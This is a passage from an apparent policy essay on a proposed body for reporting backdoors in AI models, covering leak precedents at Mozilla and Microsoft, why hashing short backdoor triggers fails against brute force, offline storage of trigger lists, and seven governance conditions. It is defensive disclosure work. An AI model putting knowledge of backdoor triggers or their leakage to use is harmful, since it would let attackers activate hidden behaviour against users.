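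Their worry has a precedent. In September 2015 Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, disclosed that an intruder had got into the restricted part of its bug database using a password that a privileged user had reused on another site. The intruder could see details of 53 severe vulnerabilities, and Mozilla believed the intruder had used one to attack Firefox users. Mozilla had already fixed 43 of the 53 by the time the intruder learned of them, but a list of triggers would stay useful to an attacker for much longer.

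Members can leak information as well. In 2012 Microsoft expelled a Chinese security company, Hangzhou DPTech, from its early-warning program after attack code for a Windows flaw appeared online. Expulsion can deter other members from leaking, but it could not make the published code secret again.

A channel couldn't keep a short trigger secret by publishing only its hash for companies to screen prompts against. A vocabulary of 50,000 words allows 2.5 billion two-word phrases, and anyone with a single modern graphics card could hash all of them within seconds and see which one matches.

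A trigger is less likely to leak if fewer copies of it exist. The testers should keep their list of triggers on computers with no internet connection, and the body's ordinary case files can refer to each trigger by number. The testers would have to log every use of a trigger so that they could trace a leak. Outsiders would have to send the testers any derivative they wanted checked, which would cause delays, but these should be tolerable because there will probably be few confirmed backdoors at first.

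### Minimum conditions

CERT/CC and OpenSSF each meet some of the conditions that these precedents support, but neither clearly meets all of them.

1. The body has several funders and a year's reserve, and other organisations hold copies of its records and may continue them.
2. Public records are free to read and anyone can submit a report, whether or not they are a member.
3. Nobody who publishes, hosts or directly competes with an artifact decides whether to list it. When a case divides countries, at least one team of testers comes from a third.
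4. A regulator does not collect the reports, and any government that receives them has agreed in writing how it may use them.
5. Members sign a contract on confidentiality and on answering requests, so that sharing can continue if the 2015 Act lapses. The contract can't replace the Act's protection against lawsuits from outsiders.
6. Triggers stay out of the main database and go only to those who need them, with special terms for recipients who must report them to a government.
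7. The body publishes yearly counts of the reports it received, the warnings it sent and the time each took. A body as opaque as the Frontier Model Forum would be asking for trust without giving people a way to check that it deserved it.
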